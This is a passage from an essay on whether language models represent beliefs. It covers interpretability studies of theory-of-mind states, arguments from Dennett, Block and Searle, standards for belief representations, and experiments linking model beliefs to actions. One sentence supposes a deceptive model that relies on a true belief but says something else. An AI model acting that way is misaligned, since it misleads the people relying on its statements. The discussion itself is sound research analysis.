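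A sceptic could still describe the network's state as a behavioural abstraction, since it groups histories of behaviour that lead to the same expectations. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint sequence of two streams of data can be described as the work of two agents responding to each other, so finding a separate state for each stream doesn't show that agents produced them. For some simulated pairs, the researchers did not find states that they could steer in this way.

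### A belief, or a value filed under a name?

The demand for unique causal work could concern what a claim about mental-state representations means, what evidence supports it, or whether the creature needs such representations. The studies of language models do well on the first. Prakash and colleagues specify which state does what, at which step, and what happens if someone changes it. No one has been able to do this for a chimpanzee. The studies also do well on the second, insofar as they show that the states affect the answers. On the third, Penn and Povinelli's substitution argument still implies that some other network could work without these states. But removing the belief router from OLMo 2 left it unable to answer questions about belief, which is direct evidence about what this particular network can do without it.

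None of this shows that the states are about minds. When a story says that Anna believes the cup is blue, a model might simply store "blue" with "Anna" and "cup", as it would store the colour of her coat. Computer scientists call this variable binding. Prakash and colleagues present their lookbacks as a form of it, and earlier research had found similar marks in models tracking which object is where. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) suggests that activation patching in general may work by changing which value fills which role. In OLMo 2 13B, patches built from such roles and values had nearly the same effects as ordinary patches.

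Steele and colleagues' router separates what Anna thinks from what is so, but this need not go beyond binding. They report in a companion paper that the same arrangement handles what is true in a painting, in a story or at another time. A painting can show a blue cup when the real one is red, and a model can keep the two colours apart without any idea of a mind. Anna's belief differs from the painting in that, together with what she wants, it affects what she does.

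An intervention could test for this. Take the version of the story in which Noor sees the swap, and suppose researchers have found a state that makes the model say that she believes the pitcher contains almond milk. They change it to "oat milk", and then ask about other things:

| Question | Before the change | After, if the state represents her belief | After, if it only completes "Noor thinks" |
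|---|---|---|---|
| What does Noor think is in the pitcher? | Almond milk | Oat milk | Oat milk |
| What will she do with it? | Pour it away | Serve it | Pour it away |
| What will she tell the customer it is? | Almond milk | Oat milk | Almond milk |
| How does she feel about it? | Annoyed | Content | Annoyed |
| What is really in the pitcher? | Almond milk | Almond milk | Almond milk |

This prediction follows from Whiten's hub variable, but researchers can now set the variable themselves. They would have to find the state using only questions about belief, to avoid building the other effects into it. They should also vary what Noor wants. If the customer had asked for almond milk, the same change should make the model predict that she will pour the milk away. A value stored for Noor could have opposite effects on her actions only if the model combined it with what she wants.

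A second experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes closest with an ordinary language model. They took the joint direction they had found using questions about belief and applied it while the models answered questions about what the character would do. Correct predictions in false-belief stories rose from 30% to 40% in Mistral and from 48% to 57% in DeepSeek, while a random direction gave 31% and 42%. So part of what controls answers about belief also affects predicted actions. But the effect is small, and a general push away from the factual answer could also produce it.

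Other studies have parts of the right design. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that uses explicit variables for people's beliefs to predict how they will act in disasters. When the researchers kept the observations fixed and reversed a strong belief, the predicted action often changed. But they had designed the model's predictions to depend on these variables, so the result doesn't show that a language model would learn to work this way. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a single number for each case was enough to reconstruct the most capable models' answers to 16 different prompts. We would expect this if one state controlled all the answers, but the number stood for what the model itself seemed to believe, and the researchers didn't alter any state inside the model.

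There is some reason to expect mixed results. The models that say Mary doesn't know about the mould, and then predict that she will report it, behave like the last column of the table. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) had the model infer people's beliefs and desires from their actions in two settings, one with containers and one with films. Its inferences about beliefs in one setting predicted those in the other fairly well, but its inferences about desires did not. A model could have a usable state for beliefs and still fail to predict actions because it handles desires badly. Researchers could investigate this by removing the belief router that Steele and colleagues found. If a model uses its representation of Anna's belief to predict what she will do, then without the router it should predict that she will act on the facts, even when the question doesn't contain the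 word "thinks".

Even if a model passed, a sceptic could say that the state represents what was in the pitcher when Noor last saw it, and that the model has learned from text how people act, talk and feel based on what they last saw. Researchers could answer this by having someone tell Noor about the swap instead of letting her see it, or by having her infer it from an empty almond-milk carton. Steele and colleagues found that asserted and derived beliefs fill the same slot, which suggests that a model might treat such cases alike. If information from all these sources set the same state, and changing that state altered Noor's actions, words and feelings in ways that depended on what she wanted, the state would have most of the causal role of a belief attribution. It would also meet Buckner's standard better if the model could learn new signs of what Noor believes from a few examples and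 use them to set the same state.

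## Attributing understanding and beliefs to artificial agents

Suppose an AI agent with access to a company's calendars and email books a room for Tuesday for a meeting that is on Wednesday. A manager who says the agent believes the meeting is on Tuesday is attributing a belief to the agent itself, whereas the studies of Noor and her pitcher tested whether a model represents what somebody else believes.

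Povinelli's demand applies to the manager too. She has seen only what the agent did, and she could say simply that it booked a room for Tuesday. Her attribution might help her better predict what else the agent will do, such as buy a train ticket for Tuesday morning and send a reminder on Monday. Or it might add the claim that one state inside the agent produces all these outputs, and that changing this state would change them all. Dennett holds that successful prediction is enough for belief. The philosopher Ned Block argues that the inner process matters as well, at least for intelligence. John Searle, also a philosopher, argues that even the right inner process would not give the agent's states any meaning.

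### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Dennett calls the manager's method the intentional strategy. The manager treats the agent as rational, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett contrasts this with predicting a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up or from its design. People who expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time are relying on its design, and need not know whether it contains gears or chips.

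According to Dennett, any system that the intentional strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. The only way to confirm that it has beliefs is to see how well the strategy works, so nobody has to find them inside it. His examples include a chess computer that leaves a knight alone because it knows that taking it would eventually lose it a rook and, more modestly, a thermostat that turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough.

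Dennett thinks that whether something has beliefs is an objective matter. If astrology had successfully predicted some people's behaviour, that would also have been an objective fact about them. In *Real Patterns*, he says that centres of gravity are real because they are good abstract objects. Taking a chair apart won't reveal its centre of gravity, but knowing where it is helps us predict when the chair will tip over. The centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he has ever lost is just as well defined, but he considers it trivial.

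Dennett also argues that a complete physical prediction would leave something out. *The intentional stance* quotes a passage in which a Martian has charted every physical path that events could take. Without the idea of belief, the Martian would marvel that a human's much simpler prediction comes true whichever path events follow. The manager can likewise predict that the agent will buy a Tuesday ticket without knowing which website it will use.

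Critics object that a theory on which thermostats have beliefs sets the standard too low. The requirement that behaviour be "voluminously" predictable partly meets this objection. Treating a thermostat as a believer yields one kind of prediction, which anyone who knows what the switch does could make as easily. But if we treat the office agent as a believer, we can make predictions about tickets, reminders and answers to questions that nobody could work out by hand from the billions of numbers in its language model. This benefits the person making the attribution, but as in the dispute about chimpanzees and simplicity, a description that saves an observer effort need not correspond to any single state in the thing described.

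### A machine with every answer stored

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that behaves intelligently although nobody who knew how it worked would call it intelligent. It holds typed conversations of up to an hour:

1. Programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one side's contributions are all sensible. To keep them consistent, they write that side as a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would speak.
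2. Someone types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The person types another sentence, C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

Block's imagined machine has a sensible reply to anything, but he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in advance. Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He doesn't think the process has to resemble a human one, so Martians who processed information quite differently could still be intelligent.

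Penn and Povinelli's substitution argument, like Block's argument, compares two creatures that behave alike but differ internally. Penn and Povinelli conclude that behaviour alone cannot reveal the difference, while Block concludes that it matters anyway.

The main reply is that nobody could build the machine. By Block's rough figures, there are about 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. The machine would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. One could amend the definition to exclude systems that need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block replies that anyone who does this accepts his conclusion,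 since the amendment sets a condition on the inner process.

He is right about the definition, but size still matters when people judge real machines. A language model with 70 billion parameters is far too small to store Block's list. If it responds well in enough unfamiliar conversations, it must be working out at least some of its replies, so its behaviour is evidence about its inner process.

Block also describes a smaller hybrid that combines a limited store of conversations with a set of tricks, and that might do as well as most people. The tricks would be like those of a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. If someone typed a sentence containing "father", the program might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. The models that continued the familiar story when Sam's bag was transparent behaved somewhat like this hybrid.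 A realistic worry about language models is therefore that they have stored enough to answer the questions people usually ask.

Block admits that he cannot say exactly how rich the processing must be for intelligence. For belief, Whiten's hub variable suggests part of an answer. Suppose the stored conversations have Aunt Bertha think that her nephew lives in Boston. The machine will say so if asked, and will suggest Boston restaurants for his birthday. But it contains no single state that the programmers could change to make her think he has moved to Chicago, so they would have to rewrite each conversation separately. By contrast, if the office agent's outputs all depend on one stored entry for the date of the meeting, correcting that entry will correct the ticket and the reminder too.

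### Rules without meaning

In 1980, Searle argued that running a program, however sophisticated, is not enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he doesn't know. He recognises the characters by their shapes, follows the rules, and passes out other characters, which are good answers to the questions. He is running a program by following the rulebook, but he still understands no Chinese.

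The rulebook in Searle's Chinese room could tell him to write the date of a meeting on a slip of paper, update it when news arrives, and consult it before answering questions about trains, rooms and reminders, instead of looking up stored answers as Block's machine does. The slip would then have much of the causal role of a belief. Searle objects that the characters on it mean "Tuesday" only to people who read Chinese, while in the room they are used only according to their shapes.

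The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese, just as a person can understand English though no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But if someone then told him in Chinese that the building was on fire, he might give a sensible answer in Chinese without trying to leave. His Chinese answers and his English thoughts would hardly affect each other, so his sincere report in English that he doesn't understand Chinese is weak evidence about the states that produce the Chinese answers. This weakens Searle's argument, but doesn't show that the system understands Chinese.

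In another reply, the room is connected to cameras and motors, so that the characters have regular causes and effects in the world. Searle thought the cameras would only supply more characters. Whether he was right depends on which theory of distal content is correct. On Buckner's theory, for instance, the slip could come to be about the date of the meeting if the system detected its mistakes about the date and learned to rely on better evidence.

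Searle accepted that machines could think, because he held that brains are machines of a kind and that their causal powers produce understanding. A critic objected at the time that Searle would need an abstract account of what silicon and brains have in common to recognise the same powers in silicon. If a program can reproduce everything that a belief does to behaviour and still lack meaning, then no experiment on the program's outputs or inner states could show that meaning was present. Showing that a belief plays a unique causal role in a program therefore cannot answer Searle's argument, because he grants the causal role and denies that it is enough.

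### Criteria for a belief inside a language model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set out conditions that a language model's internal state would have to meet for calling it a belief to be useful. They reject the argument that language models cannot have beliefs because they only predict the next word. Training rewarded correct predictions, but a model might make them by forming beliefs. Similarly, evolution favoured humans who left descendants, but humans also came to track the truth about many things, at least some of the time.

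They propose four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Requirement | What it asks of the state | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about things the model should know | A state for "most Westerners believe this" would be right about much the same things |
| Coherence | It gives consistent answers when researchers reword, negate or combine sentences | A state for what is true in an imaginary world would be consistent too |
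| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way for cities, numbers and other subjects | A state could be easy to read and have no effect on the model's output |
| Use | The model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output | It is hard to say what output a belief should lead to without knowing the model's goals |

Earlier attempts to find beliefs show why the requirements must be met together. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to recognise true statements from a model's activations with high accuracy, but the statements included no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had learned to detect something that coincided with truth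 only in the original set.

Use is the only one of the four criteria that requires the state to have a causal role. A state could meet the other three without affecting what the model does. To test for use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, then pushing its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was relying on that state.

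Tests that change a model's representation and check its output are easier for grammar than for beliefs. If researchers change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". A belief has no such fixed effect on what a model says, because a deceptive model would rely on a true belief as much as an honest model would, but say something else.

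To show that a state does unique causal work, researchers must show more than that the model uses it. A state representing "people usually say that umbrellas keep you dry" could lead the model to recommend an umbrella, just as a belief that umbrellas keep you dry could, and pushing either state towards "false" could change the recommendation. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to test statements that are true but that people usually deny, and check whether the state follows the truth or what people say. Accuracy and coherence therefore help to identify what the state represents, while use shows that it affects the output.

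### One number behind sixteen answers

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that researchers can find a model's beliefs from its behaviour alone. People reveal something about what they think when they accept a bet, but a language model cannot collect winnings. In September 2026, the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder tried the behavioural approach in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models hypothetical bets and other questions, and tested whether a single hidden number could predict all the answers.

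They used three settings, with 500 cases in each. Models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts, estimating the event's probability in three and making a decision in the other 13.

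Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets. In one prompt, a bet gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point if not, so it was worth accepting if the probability `p` of disease satisfied `4p > 1 − p`, or `p` above 20%. In another, the rule was to screen the patient if the probability was at least 20%, and in a third, missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. A model that assigns the disease a probability of 12% should answer no to all three, but yes to the versions with a 10% threshold.

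Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has a hidden value `z` between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They related it to each decision as follows:

`logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β × logit(z)`

`logit(z)` is the logarithm of `z / (1 − z)`. For each prompt, `α` and `β` determine how high `z` must be before the model is likely to answer yes, and how sharply its choice depends on `z`. They required `β` to be positive so that a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated `α` and `β` from some of the cases. In new cases, they worked out `z` from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then worked out `z` from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers.

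The nine models tested ranged from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable ones, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would give 50%, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The results for weaker models were much worse. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability did over 90% as well as all the other answers together.

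Smolin and Wilder could also predict the most capable models' decisions on prompts they had left out when estimating the relation, whether these were all the bets or all the prompts from one of the three settings. Weaker models were less consistent across the matched prompts and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision.

The best models therefore pass a demanding version of Dennett's test, at least for yes-or-no questions that require a single decision. Passing doesn't show that a state inside the model functions as a belief. All 16 answers about a patient depend on the same description of his age, weight and medical history, so they would rise and fall together from patient to patient even if the model weighed these facts afresh for each prompt. Block's machine could also pass if its programmers had made Aunt Bertha's stored answers about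 each patient consistent. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that their evaluation is purely predictive, and that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the patient's description fixed, had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the case, and asked for several probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in these probabilities came from which piece of reasoning the model had been given. Answers that followed the same reasoning also generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning. So part of what `z` measures develops as the model reasons, rather than being fixed by the model and the case. Researchers can also edit the reasoning.

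### Information that does not reach the action

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (October 2026) compared editing a model's reasoning with editing its activations. Okcu, Wang and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move around a nine-by-nine grid presented as text. It had to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each of 3,194 steps, it wrote out its reasoning and then chose to go left, right, up or down.

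The researchers trained probes on the model's activations just before and just after it reasoned, and tested them on situations that they had not used for training:

| What the probe had to identify | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| The agent's exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Its square, to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

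They also used the model's choices to estimate the value it assigned to each situation. From these values they calculated the belief-action gap, which is how much less value the chosen move had than the best move, given the agent's possible locations decoded by the probes. The gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, so the actions fitted the decoded information better even though that information had become less precise. But the estimated values are a weak basis for this comparison, because they predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing.

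The model's answers to direct questions are easier to interpret. Its preferred move changed 682 times during reasoning in cases where the researchers had also asked it six questions about its current situation. In only 14 of these did any answer change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The model switched from a best move to a worse one in 161 cases, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of them. In three examples, it correctly said that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. Like the models that said Mary did not know about the mould and then predicted that she would report it, this model could give the right information without acting on it.

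To find out what controls the action, Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second-choice move was correct. The model switched to that move in every case where it had been less than 70% confident of the move it made without the edit, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% confident. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

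Editing the activations of the last dozen or so tokens of reasoning had much less effect. Pushing them towards a chosen move worked no better than a random push. Even replacing all of them with activations from another decision produced that decision's move in only 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

So information that is easy to decode does not necessarily control what a model does. But the experiment does not show that the model ignored its information about the key, the door or its position. The researchers had used those last tokens to decode how settled the model was on a move, and their edits were meant to change which move it chose. They did not edit the model's representation of the agent's position and check whether the agent then moved as if it were somewhere else. The comparison also favours text, because a sentence that names the correct move gives the model an answer it only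 has to repeat. Okcu and colleagues say that the activation results do not show that the information goes unused.

An edit can also fail because it pushes a state in the wrong direction. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model long lists of random numbers centred on one value. The model learned to predict further numbers with the right average and spread, and its activations for different averages lay along a curve. When the researchers pushed the activations in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700, the spread of the model's predictions was far too wide when their average reached 500. When they followed the curve, the spread stayed much closer to the correct one. But they made these edits in the last layer, just before the model produces its output, so the change in the next number is not surprising. They did not test whether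 the same state affects anything else the model does.

The manager could apply this to the office agent. If its reasoning contains the sentence "the meeting is on Tuesday", she can change the day to Wednesday and let the agent continue. If it then rebooks the room, changes the train ticket and moves the reminder, one state controls several actions. Part of that state would be a sentence in the agent's notes, which the agent would rely on as a forgetful person might rely on a diary. Changing the day is a better test than adding "book the room for Wednesday", because the agent would have to work out what the new date implies.

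### Causal work and consciousness

Even conclusive evidence that an artificial agent represents beliefs would not show that the agent is conscious. The belief router in OLMo 2 had a causal role that no other part of the model could take over, but this has no bearing on whether the model has subjective experience. Okcu and colleagues say they use words such as "belief" and "preference" to describe what they measured, not as evidence of subjective experience.

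A lack of effects on behaviour also does not show that a conscious state is absent. Block describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam about people who feel pain but have no disposition to show it, so no test of their behaviour would reveal the pain.

Some philosophers hold that only a conscious being can have real beliefs. Searle said he believed something like this but did not know how to demonstrate it. Someone who agrees with him will deny that the office agent believes the meeting is on Tuesday, however many bookings change when the manager corrects the date. The manager can accept this and still predict the agent in the same way, because the disagreement is not about what the agent will do.
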